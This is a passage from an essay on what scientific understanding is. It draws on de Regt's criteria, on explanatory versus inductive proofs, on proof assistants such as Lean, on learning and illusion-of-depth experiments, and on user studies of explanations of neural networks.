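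The rival models give a little evidence that a usable picture is not enough for understanding. Sakurai's model is easy to picture, since the photon that passes between the electron and the proton turns into a heavier particle on the way. But physicists couldn't understand scaling with it, because its predictions about these collisions were wrong. De Regt and Khalifa agree on this point, since de Regt's first criterion requires an explanation to fit the observations.

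### Nine disciplines

De Regt drew most of his original evidence from the history of physics. In August 2026, he and nine others published *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), which compares nine fields. It examines what kinds of explanation researchers in each field give, what they use theories and models for, which qualities they value in them, and what skills they need.

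Chemistry fits the theory well. Quantum mechanics governs how molecules react, but chemists can solve its equations exactly only for the smallest molecules, so they picture the regions where electrons are likely to be and ask whether two molecules can line up so that these regions overlap. They can often tell that a bulky part of a molecule will block a reaction. The comparison cites a review that uses hardly any equations to describe how solvents affect one family of reactions. Chemists also switch between theories that contradict each other, using whichever helps with the part of the problem they are working on.

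The study of river deltas provides evidence that intelligibility depends on training. One group of researchers uses the physics of flowing water and sand to work out when a fork in a river is stable. Another studies old deposits to find out how rivers jumped to new channels in the past. Early this century, researchers recognised that an unstable fork is an important part of how a river jumps. Yet each group still finds the other's theories hard to use because it lacks the background and skills.

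The criteria fit other fields less well. Neuroscientists have many models but few general theories, so a criterion about theories is of limited use there. Daniel Kostić and Khalifa, who had earlier attacked the theory, have suggested replacing "theory" with "representation" in the second criterion, and de Regt and colleagues propose the same change to the first. Even that may not be enough for biology. A naturalist who watches animals in the field rarely calculates anything beyond simple sums, so saying that she can manage without exact calculation means little. Biologists also need to be good at handling specimens and equipment. The comparison therefore suggests that biology will need several criteria.

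Scientists in every field except mathematics gave causal explanations, and people in many fields valued theories or models they could visualise. Only theoretical physicists made much use of explanations that derive a result from general laws, the kind Hempel thought all science aimed at.

Psychology is the hardest field for de Regt's view to explain. *Does Formalising Psychological Theories Advance Scientific Understanding?* (2026), an unsigned conference abstract, discusses the influential theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. The theory is stated in ordinary words and leaves so much open that several laboratories that recently tried to repeat one of its experiments had to ask the original researchers what to do. Some psychologists want to rewrite such theories as equations. Many of their colleagues find the equations harder to use, so on de Regt's view the change should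 reduce psychologists' understanding. Those who favour it think they understand more, because the equations let them see what the theory implies. The abstract proposes a second measure, "grip", for how tightly a theory constrains what you should expect.

The objection raises a real problem, since vagueness can make a theory easy to use. A psychologist who can explain any result with such a theory may feel that she has a good sense of its consequences. But de Regt could say that nobody can recognise the consequences of a theory that has no definite ones, so the verbal theory only seemed intelligible. He would then need a way to tell when scientists are recognising a consequence and when they are making it up.

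### Who chooses the cases

De Regt and colleagues say they set out to highlight practices that their theory can account for, which makes the agreement among nine fields less impressive. It shows that each field has some practices that fit the theory, but not how many don't. Criteria that didn't fit were changed. Improving a theory is reasonable, but if every field can have its own test of intelligibility, it's hard to think of a finding that would count against the theory.

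A philosopher with a different theory can choose different cases. *Phenomenological understanding and electric eels* (Gervais, 2017) describes how European scholars in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries tried to explain how a South American eel numbs anyone who touches it. They proposed fermentation, animal spirits, tiny particles shot out at high speed, and electricity. Live eels rarely survived the voyage to Europe, so the naturalist Jean Allemand wrote to a friend in the Dutch colonies, Laurens Storm van 's Gravensande, who had once taken a shock from a Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Storm van 's Gravensande touched an eel and reported that it felt the same. Gervais calls recognizing this similarity a kind of understanding that is unrelated to the ability to use a theory.

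Van 's Gravensande probably didn't understand why the eel numbed people. He had excellent evidence that the cause was electrical, but he didn't know how an animal could produce electricity, and he couldn't have said much about what would happen if the eel were bigger or the water saltier. Gervais himself says the sensation served as evidence for a hypothesis. So the episode is easier to see as a discovery that came before the understanding than as a new kind of understanding.

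Case histories are most useful for refuting claims about all of science. If physicists came to understand atoms with a theory they couldn't picture, then understanding doesn't require picturing, however the case was chosen. Case histories are much less reliable for showing what usually happens, because historians know how each story ended and tend to write about the pictures that worked, not the ones physicists soon discarded. Feynman's partons, for example, are famous because physicists later accepted quarks.

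One way to avoid this is to watch scientists before anyone knows how their work will turn out. The KLI, an Austrian research institute, describes how the philosopher Luana Poliseli followed an ecological project as it happened. She could see understanding develop gradually, which reconstructions from published papers tend to hide. However, she also helped produce the practice she was studying, because she worked with the ecologist on guidelines for building the explanation and based them partly on philosophers' theories of mechanisms.

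### Two proofs about odd numbers

The comparison is simpler in mathematics. In Bjorken's case the evidence improved at the same time as the picture, but two proofs of the same theorem can leave you equally sure that it's true, so anything you get from one and not the other must be something other than certainty.

The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

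One proof uses induction, which means showing that the claim holds for the first case and that whenever it holds for one case it holds for the next. For *n* = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose the claim holds for *n*, so that

1 + 3 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*².

The next odd number is 2*n* + 1. Adding it to both sides gives a total of *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². So the claim holds for *n* + 1 as well, and therefore for every *n*.

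The other proof cuts a square into layers. Here is a four-by-four square, with each position labelled by its layer:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, and there are three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each layer after the first is L-shaped. The *k*th layer has *k* positions down its right-hand side and *k* along the bottom, but the corner belongs to both, so it has 2*k* − 1 positions, which is the *k*th odd number. The first *n* layers fill an *n*-by-*n* square, so the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

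Both proofs are valid, and anyone who follows the first should have no doubt left. But the induction doesn't show where the square came from. You had to guess *n*² before you could start, and the algebra then confirmed your guess. With the layers, you can see a square being built. De Regt and colleagues describe the difference in the usual way, saying that every proof shows *that* a theorem is true but only an explanatory proof also shows *why*.

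The layers also make other sums easy to find. The numbers 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 are layers four to eight of an eight-by-eight square, so they fill all of it except a three-by-three corner, and their sum is 64 − 9 = 55. If we start with two dots side by side instead of one, the layers have 2, 4, 6 and so on, and they build up a rectangle that is one dot longer than it is wide. The first *n* even numbers therefore add up to *n*(*n* + 1). Somebody who had only followed the induction would have to guess this formula before proving it.

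Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory. De Regt and colleagues describe Mark Steiner's proposal that an explanatory proof derives the result from the property that characterises its subject. The proof by layers fits this proposal because it depends on what a square is, though Steiner's account has technical problems. Marc Lange has argued that proofs by induction generally don't explain at all. An inductive proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² usually starts at *n* = 1. You could instead start at *n* = 5, by checking that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, and then show that the claim passes from each number to the one above it and to the one below it. If both proofs were explanatory, the case of 1 would help to explain the case of 5 and vice versa, but they can't explain each other. The layers avoid this problem because you can count the *n*th square directly, without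 relying on any smaller one.

But the difference between the two proofs may depend partly on the reader. The induction uses the fact that *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². A good algebraist may read that line as a square getting a new border, and so find the layers in the first proof. You would expect this if, as de Regt thinks, intelligibility depends on the skills of the people who use a theory. This also means you can't always tell just by examining a proof whether it will give someone understanding.

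### What people who understand a proof can do

Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. Carl Friedrich Gauss published six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, and left two more in his papers. He can't have written so many proofs to make sure the theorem was true.

In *Understanding proofs* (2008), Jeremy Avigad suggests that when we say someone understands a proof, we mean they have certain abilities. They can fill in the details when a sceptic challenges a step, outline the proof, and distinguish the key idea from the routine parts. They can also say where the proof uses each assumption and what goes wrong without it, and adapt the argument to prove something else. According to de Regt and colleagues, he compares understanding to choosing promising routes from the many roads in a mathematical landscape.

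If you add odd numbers starting from 3 instead of 1, you get 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, which isn't a square. A person who understands the layers can explain that the total is one short of a square because the top left-hand corner is missing. She can also explain why you can't skip an odd number, since leaving out a layer leaves a hole.

Some of the abilities Avigad lists need more insight than others. A computer program can fill in every logical step of a proof more reliably than any mathematician can, but this amounts to checking the proof, which is not the same as understanding it. The abilities that seem closest to understanding require a person to tell which parts of the proof matter. An inferential theorist could say that a person can do this because she sees how the result follows, and Avigad's list doesn't rule that out. The list is still a great help, because a teacher can test for the abilities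 even if philosophers disagree about what produces them.

### Four colours

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four are enough in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

The strategy is fairly easy to follow. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and that the smallest of them contains a country with only three neighbours. Shrinking that country until it disappears leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for it. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth free. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain a country with three neighbours. In 1879, Alfred Kempe found a cleverer argument for countries with four neighbours, and thought he had one for five.

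Kempe argued that the smallest map needing five colours could not contain a country with five neighbours or fewer. This would have proved that four colours are always enough, because such a map must contain one. On a map where borders always meet in threes, each country can be given a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours, with the sea counted as a country. The scores always add up to 12. (A cube has six faces with four neighbours each, and 6 × 2 = 12.) Since the total is positive, some country must have five neighbours or fewer. But in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in Kempe's argument for countries with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours with a list of nearly two thousand clusters of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of these clusters, and used a computer to show that it couldn't contain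 any of them.

A reader can understand much of the proof. She can outline it and explain why dealing with every cluster is enough. But if she asks why every cluster on the list is harmless, the only answer is that the computer checked them all and found that they were. In the odd numbers example, by contrast, one picture covers every case.

Some mathematicians worried that the program might contain an error. In 2005 Georges Gonthier addressed this by having the whole proof checked in Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. By then other mathematicians had reduced the list to 633 clusters, but the proof still relied on checking a list. William Thurston had already argued, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof came from mathematicians' desire to understand the proof as well as to know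 that the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Proof assistants can help mathematicians understand why a result holds. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help in checking a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He was nearly sure of the proof, but it was so complicated that he still had some doubts. A group of mathematicians began to translate it into Lean, another proof assistant. Six months later, with the hardest part done, Scholze wrote that when he posed the challenge he hadn't understood why the argument worked. The translation had forced everyone to spell out some geometry that he had taken for granted, which made him realise that the key step was to turn a problem about badly behaved shapes into one about well-behaved ones.

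Scholze had written the proof himself and could presumably have defended any line of it, yet he didn't fully understand it. This is only one case, and we have only his word for what he understood and when. But his understanding came from the work of writing the proof out in detail. If Lean had only confirmed that the proof was correct, he would have lost his doubts without learning why it worked.

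On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that many of them come with proofs in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that they include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and that OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

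Suppose Lean accepts the proof of one of these theorems. If the theorem stated in Lean is the one the manuscript describes, which a person still has to check, you can be almost certain that it's true. You also know that it follows from the axioms of mathematics. You are then in much the same position as the person in Strevens's example who hears from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's but can't see how.

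This refutes the idea that being certain of a result, and certain that it follows, is enough to understand it. It doesn't refute the knowledge account, because Khalifa can say that someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof doesn't know which facts explain the theorem or how they are linked to it, and so doesn't know its explanation.

It also doesn't matter that a machine wrote the proofs. If one of the manuscripts contains an argument as clear as the L-shaped layers, a mathematician who reads it will understand the theorem just as well as if a colleague had written it. She might even learn more from a clear argument that Lean hasn't checked than from a checked one that runs through six hundred cases. But somebody has to read the manuscripts, and at a week each, that would take one mathematician almost fourteen years.

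## Experiments on learners and on how people judge understanding

Working physicists and mathematicians can usually both calculate and explain, so it's hard to tell from them whether someone could do one without the other. Students are more useful because many learn to calculate before they can explain.

### Fifteen hundred physics problems

Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied Korean students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook physics problems, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with the formulas or the mathematics, but they still had common confusions about basic mechanics. The number of problems a student had solved was only weakly correlated with how well they understood the concepts.

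A typical textbook problem is to calculate how high a ball will go if you throw it straight up at 20 metres per second. The answer is *v*²/2*g*, or about 20 metres. A conceptual question might be which forces act on the ball as it rises, ignoring air resistance. Only gravity does, but many people who can do the calculation say there is also an upward force left over from the throw. They can keep believing this for years, because the formula gives the right height whatever they believe about forces.

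The students estimated their own totals, and errors in their estimates could hide some of the correlation. Everyone had solved at least 300 problems, so we can't tell from this study whether the first few hundred help. *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics* reports a more direct comparison. In it, 68 students watched videos of an expert solving five problems, then took a test with five calculations and four conceptual questions. Getting a calculation right didn't correlate with getting the matching conceptual question right. A modest correlation could go undetected in a sample of 68, but a strong one should have been visible.

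These results refute the idea that understanding mechanics is just being able to solve standard problems, since the students have that skill and don't understand. They also seem to count against the ability account, but Hills can reply that answering a conceptual question takes an ability too, and that these students lack it. De Regt has an even stronger reply, because on his test a theory is intelligible to someone if they can recognise its consequences without exact calculation, which is roughly what a conceptual question requires. A defender of the knowledge account can say that students who believe in a force that doesn't exist don't know the correct explanation. The experiments show that students can have one skill without another, and nobody has measured the students' insight except by asking them to do something with it.

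### Procedures and concepts in mathematics

Teachers have long argued about whether children should first learn how to do a calculation or what it means. In 2001 Bethany Rittle-Johnson, Robert Siegler and Martha Alibali published experiments in which schoolchildren practised placing decimals on a number line. A child who thinks 0.25 is bigger than 0.7, because 25 is bigger than 7, will put them in the wrong order. Children who started with a better idea of what decimals mean improved more at placing them, and those who improved more then made larger gains on questions about what decimals mean. The researchers concluded that each kind of knowledge helps build the other.

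If each helps to produce the other, they can't be the same thing, at least as these tests measured them. This is a problem for anyone who thinks understanding decimals is just skill at one procedure, but not for Hills, whose list includes several abilities. It also means that a child who can only follow the procedure may be partway to understanding it.

### Learning by explaining

Children in another of Rittle-Johnson's experiments, aged 8 to 11, practised problems such as

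7 + 3 + 4 = 7 + __.

Many children write 14 in the blank because they take the equals sign as an instruction to add up whatever comes before it. Lombrozo reports in *The structure and function of explanations* that children whom the experimenter prompted to explain the practice problems did better on new problems involving subtraction. Psychologists call such success on unfamiliar problems "transfer".

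Prompting people to explain also helps them learn from a text. Modrek and Lombrozo (2024), in *Allow Me to Explain*, describe a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds read about how blood circulates. Those who had to explain the text as they read learned more, and pupils with low scores on a standardised test benefited about as much as those with high scores. According to Lombrozo's review, explaining something to yourself works better than reading it twice or thinking aloud, and it helps most reliably with transferring what you learned to new problems.

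Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman tested the effect of explaining on children who were mostly three years old. In the problems they used, somebody moves an object while a bear is napping, and the bear will want the object later. Three-year-olds usually predict that he will look in its new place, although he has no way of knowing it's there. One group worked through 24 such problems in 12 sessions and had to explain every correct answer. A comparison group worked through 24 problems in fewer sessions and explained half of the answers. Only the first group succeeded on a new kind of problem. Lombrozo credits the explaining, because both groups got the same amount of feedback. But the first group's practice was also spread over more sessions, which can help people learn too.

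Newman's inferential account fits these experiments well, because prompting people to explain makes them draw the inferences he thinks understanding requires. Hills could say that the children practised one of the abilities on her list, explaining things in their own words, and got better at another, dealing with similar cases. On the knowledge account, the children who explained may just have discovered more facts, for example that the two sides of an equals sign stand for the same number.

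In the equals-sign experiment, the children who explained did better on the new problems, but they improved no more than the others on a separate test of conceptual knowledge. This fits poorly with the inferential account, because if explaining had helped them see why the procedure works, we would expect them to have improved more on the conceptual test too. Perhaps that test was too crude to detect a difference, or perhaps explaining gave them a more flexible procedure but not much insight.

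Children who explain well may also do better at school later. In Modrek and Lombrozo's own study, 127 New York pupils examined data about imaginary astronauts, decided whether factors such as fitness and family size affected performance, and explained their conclusions. Better explanations predicted slightly higher scores in mathematics and English the following year, even after allowing for earlier scores. A second study, of 20,384 pupils, found a similar link using pupils' own reports of how they explain. Nobody assigned these pupils to explain more or less, so the link may have another cause. The New York pupils' explanation scores also included credit for interpreting the data correctly, so they partly measure reasoning.

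Even if explaining turned out to be the best way to learn anything, understanding might not consist in explaining. Infection and vaccination can both make you immune to measles, but neither is part of the immunity it produces. Similarly, explaining, drawing inferences or solving problems might produce understanding without being part of it.

### Explaining how a zip works

Most people think they know how a zip works, but many couldn't explain it. The slider has a wedge at the top and a narrowing channel below it. Pulling the slider up squeezes the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that each tooth slots into a gap on the other side. Pulling it down drives the wedge between the rows and forces them apart.

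In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and can openers before and after trying to explain how they work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. People first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of how 48 items work. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again.

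People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before, which Rozenblit and Keil called the "illusion of explanatory depth". People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (2004), Mills and Keil studied the illusion in 48 children from each of three grades, starting with kindergarten. Other researchers have found it in experts.

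It also affects people's views on politics. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Kling quotes a summary of experiments in which Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how a policy would work. People became less sure that they understood the policy, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinions didn't have these effects. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with about a thousand people, people's ratings of their own understanding fell again, but their opinions didn't become more moderate.

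People may rate their understanding highly at first because they have a different question in mind. Someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. This confusion probably doesn't fully explain the high ratings, because Rozenblit and Keil showed people what they meant by deep understanding before asking for any ratings. But a few examples may not be enough to overcome a lifelong habit of taking such questions to be about use.

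Hills could point out that people treat failing to explain something as a reason to think they don't understand it. But the knowledge account explains the result at least as well, because most people who can't explain a zip have never learned about the wedge, so they lack the facts as well as the ability. To separate the accounts, researchers could teach everyone the explanation, check that they remember it, and then ask them to work out something new, such as why a zip comes apart behind a worn slider. If people who remembered the explanation perfectly still rated their understanding lower after failing at this, they would be treating understanding as more than knowing the explanation.

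The contrast with procedures is harder to interpret. People judge their know-how quite accurately, which could mean that understanding a mechanism isn't a kind of know-how. But the difference could also come from feedback, since someone who has cooked pasta has found out whether it was edible, while people can use a zip every day without ever having to explain how it works.

### The feeling of understanding

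The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is correct. He blamed overconfidence and hindsight bias, which makes people overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. After a bank fails, for instance, almost any story about reckless lending can make the failure seem inevitable, and the story then feels like an explanation. In Trout's view, an explanation is good because it is accurate, whether or not it satisfies anyone.

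*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to support a similar distinction between understanding something and feeling that one understands it, and argues that scientists may have the same illusion. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that psychologists may have it when they feel that a simple explanation has made a complex phenomenon clear. Easy access to information may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count something as known when they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI system.

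None of this refutes de Regt or Bourget, since neither thinks that understanding is a matter of having this feeling. It does affect the evidence from scientific practice, much of which consists of scientists reporting whether they understood something. People tend to think they understand more than they do, so Scholze was probably right when he said that he hadn't understood why his own proof worked. We should be more suspicious of people who say that they do understand, including those who say it after reading an explanation of a neural network's output.

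### Knowing why the dinosaurs died out

Philosophers often rely on what seems natural to say about someone like Pritchard's boy, who has heard that faulty wiring burned down his house but has no idea how. In *Depth and deference*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) asked members of the public about similar cases.

In their first experiment, with 142 people, some read about Richard, who has learned that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but can't answer any further questions about it. On a seven-point scale, people agreed more strongly that Richard *knows* why the orbit has these oddities than that he *understands* why. In a version where Richard had never made the connection, people gave low ratings for both.

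In the second experiment, 99 people read about Edward, a student who learns in stages why the dinosaurs died out. On Monday he has no idea. On Tuesday he learns that an asteroid caused it, but he can't say how. Then he learns that the debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants growing, and finally he can explain the whole mechanism, including why other asteroids didn't do the same. Ratings of his knowledge and his understanding both rose at each stage, but after Monday the ratings for understanding were always lower than those for knowledge.

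The researchers suspected that people use the word "understand" to pick out experts. They asked 65 people about eight characters who each make an X appear on a computer screen by accidentally leaning on the keyboard. One character can say only which keys he leaned on, while another has learned more about the machine than anyone else. Participants' ratings of how well a character understood why the X appeared predicted whether they would consult that character about a technical problem better than their ratings of the character's knowledge did, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.68. For the narrow question of how to make an X appear, both correlations were about 0.86. In a fourth experiment, with 47 people, the difference was similar, and participants also expected characters who understood to be better at fixing the computer themselves.

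Wilkenfeld and colleagues excluded many participants, mostly because they didn't finish or wrongly answered questions about the stories. The first experiment excluded 188 people and kept 142. They also acknowledge that a correlation with expertise doesn't prove that people use the word "understanding" to find experts.

These findings support Pritchard against anyone who thinks that "knows why" and "understands why" mean the same, but they don't show what more understanding requires. Richard lacks an ability, because he can't answer follow-up questions. He also lacks insight, because in the story he doesn't see any connections between what he knows about Mercury and what he knows about relativity. And he knows less than someone who could explain the orbit, so a defender of the knowledge account can say that people simply expect more knowledge from someone who "understands". To test this reply,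 we would need a story about a man who has memorised every step of the explanation but can't use it.

### Understanding by luck

Another argument against the knowledge account depends on luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who learns how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America from the one accurate history book among many bad ones. He thinks she understands this but doesn't know it, because she could easily have picked up the wrong book. Grimm thinks this kind of luck rules out understanding as well as knowledge.

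Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, tested these claims in five experiments with between 46 and 154 people each. One used Grimm's example, in which Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer smash a chestnut. The blacksmith likes to bring the hammer down just after the heat of the anvil has burst the chestnut, but this time he is a few milliseconds early and the hammer breaks it. Becky is right about the cause, although on any other occasion she would have been wrong. People readily said that she both knew and understood why the chestnut exploded. When Becky instead hallucinated a scene that happened to match what was going on in front of her, ratings for both fell to about the middle of the scale.

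People also credited the lucky reader of the history book with both knowing and understanding why the Comanche were dominant. A more extreme version, in which the book's author had hallucinated the whole history and happened to get it right, did not support Kvanvig's claim either. People gave that reader less credit for both knowledge and understanding. Luck did not reduce credit for knowledge more than credit for understanding in any of the five experiments.

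This favours the knowledge account, or at least removes one argument against it. The evidence is not conclusive, because it consists largely of failures to find a difference in fairly small samples. But the researchers repeatedly found no difference, even when the same person rated both knowledge and understanding.

Philosophers may answer differently. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, analysed responses from 448 people, some of whom they had recruited through philosophy blogs. In one story a scientist called Kate finds out why a chemical reaction occurred by using the only instrument on the table that nobody has tampered with. In the comparison story all the instruments work. The average ratings for this pair of stories and another like it, on a seven-point scale, were:

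| Statement | Training in philosophy | Lucky | Not lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands why | No graduate degree | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| Understands why | Graduate degree | 5.35 | 5.24 |
| Knows that | No graduate degree | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Knows that | Graduate degree | 4.73 | 5.49 |

People with a graduate degree in philosophy seem to think that luck undermines knowledge but not understanding, as Pritchard's theory predicts. Carter and colleagues suggest that training may make people better judges. But in these stories, the effect of luck on ratings of knowledge did not differ significantly between people with and without the degree. And the 24 people who claimed a high degree of expertise in epistemology rated understanding much lower in the lucky cases, at 4.64 against 5.85. Philosophy students also commonly learn that this sort of luck rules out knowledge, but they have no standard verdict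 about understanding to learn, so the graduates' answers may partly reflect what they were taught.

### What people's use of the word can settle

Another result from the same study shows why it is risky to base a theory directly on people's answers. Charlie learns how to change a light bulb from correct instructions in a library book. People agreed more strongly that he knew *how* to change it when all the other copies of the book were fakes (5.80) than when all the copies were reliable (4.93). Taken at face value, these answers would imply that adding fake books to a library can improve someone's know-how, which would be a strange conclusion. Carter and colleagues found the result almost inexplicable.

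Surveys are still useful when a philosopher's argument depends on what people would ordinarily say. If Kvanvig separated knowledge from understanding only because it's natural to describe his reader as understanding without knowing, the experiments would be a serious problem for him. But he also argues on theoretical grounds that understanding depends on how a person's beliefs fit together, not on where they came from. How people use the word can't by itself prove or refute that claim.

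People can also use a word consistently and be wrong about what it refers to. In a cool room, almost everyone will say that a metal chair is colder than a wooden one, although both are at the same temperature. They are responding to how fast each chair draws heat from the hand, and metal does this faster than wood. Similarly, people may be responding to expertise when they say that someone understands why the dinosaurs died out. Expertise usually comes with more facts, more abilities and more insight, so we can't tell from these judgments which of the three understanding requires.

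## Experiments in which people are given explanations of a network

It is easier to test whether someone understands a neural network than whether they understand why the dinosaurs died out, because researchers can check predictions by running the network on any input, but they can't rerun the extinction under different conditions. Researchers also control exactly what explanation people get.

In a typical experiment, people see some inputs with the network's outputs. Some of them also get explanations, such as a heat map over each X-ray that marks the patches that pushed the network towards "pneumonia". Everyone then predicts the network's outputs for new X-rays, a task researchers call forward simulation. If the people who had explanations predict better than those who didn't, they learned something about the network from the explanations.

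In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the network's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict what the network will output for an altered input, such as the same X-ray with the corner label painted over. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a harder task in which people must find a change to the input that gives a different output.

Forward simulation fits the ability account best, because it tests whether people can do something with what they have learned. It is also close to de Regt's test of whether someone can foresee a theory's consequences. Counterfactual simulation tests the ability to deal with similar cases, which is on Hills's list. On the inferential account, how people reach their predictions matters, and a score doesn't measure that. Some researchers also ask people to describe the rule the network follows. This comes closest to testing the knowledge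 account, although someone may know a rule and struggle to put it into words.

People can do well on these tests without understanding the network. If they see an explanation for the same input whose output they have to predict, it may give away the answer. And if the network is usually right, a good radiologist can predict its outputs just by reading the X-rays correctly.

### Film reviews and incomes

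Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid both problems. They recruited 32 students to predict the outputs of two networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

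One of the five kinds of explanation was LIME, a popular form of feature attribution. It fits a much simpler model to the network's behaviour on inputs similar to the one it is explaining. For a film review, the simple model was

score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅*z*₅,

where *b* is a baseline, *w*ᵢ is the weight of a particular word, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if the review contains that word and 0 if it doesn't.

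For example, the network gave a positive verdict on the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the verdict on a computer-altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The positive words were still there and "bothers" is similar to "sucks", so the explanation suggested that the verdict would stay the same, which it did. With explanations from LIME or one other method, students got this right five times out of six, up from three out of six.

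Only two of Hase and Bansal's twenty comparisons showed a clear benefit. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, and a method that compares each input with a similar example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points, from 63%. With the paper's standard of significance, you would expect about one of the twenty to look like a success even if no method worked. But the estimates were so imprecise that the comparisons could have missed some real benefits.

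The students also rated how well each explanation showed them why the network gave its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who gave an explanation a higher rating were more likely to predict correctly.

### A flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people about the prices of flats in New York. The model was a linear regression, not a neural network, and estimated a price by adding a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's estimates. One version of the model used two features of a flat and another used eight.

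People who could see the two-feature model's formula were the best at predicting its estimates, as one would expect. But the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. When people gave their own estimates of that flat's price, those who could see the formula corrected the mistake less than those who couldn't.

This probably happened because the formula gave people so much to look at that they didn't notice the odd layout. When the researchers added a note pointing it out, the difference almost disappeared. So these people knew that the model added a fixed amount for each bathroom, and they could see that the flat had three, but many didn't connect the two facts until the note drew their attention to the layout. A defender of the inferential account could cite this as a clear example of the gap between having an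 explanation and using it. But it was a lapse of attention, and the same people could presumably have seen the problem if anyone had asked them about it.

### Where to look and what to look for

A year after Hase and Bansal's study, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reported a larger one with 1,150 people and three image networks. People saw heat maps while they were learning but not during the test, so the maps couldn't give away the answers. The researchers measured the usefulness of an explanation as

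usefulness = (accuracy after learning with explanations) / (accuracy after learning without them).

One network was supposed to tell huskies from wolves, but it had learned to rely on the background, which was snow or grass. By the last session, people who had learned with the best kind of heat map predicted 84% of the network's outputs, compared with 63% for people who had learned without maps. A second network sorted leaves from two families of plants, and the best maps improved people's predictions less, from 79% to 86%. The third network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six kinds of map helped people predict when it would.

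Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows people where to look but not what to look for. If the map highlights the snow behind a husky, people can quickly guess the network's rule. But if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, they still can't tell whether the network uses the ears' size, shape or colour. In line with this, maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two kinds of image looked alike. Three tasks aren't enough to establish the pattern, but the idea fits the case of Pritchard's boy, who knows that the wiring caused the fire but not how.

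The researchers measured how faithful each map was to the network by deleting the parts of an image that the map ranked as most important and checking how far the network's score fell. The maps that did well on this measure helped people no more than the others, and perhaps a little less. But the maps also differed in how complicated they looked, and researchers disagree about whether deleting parts of an image is a good way to measure faithfulness.

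### Heat maps that miss

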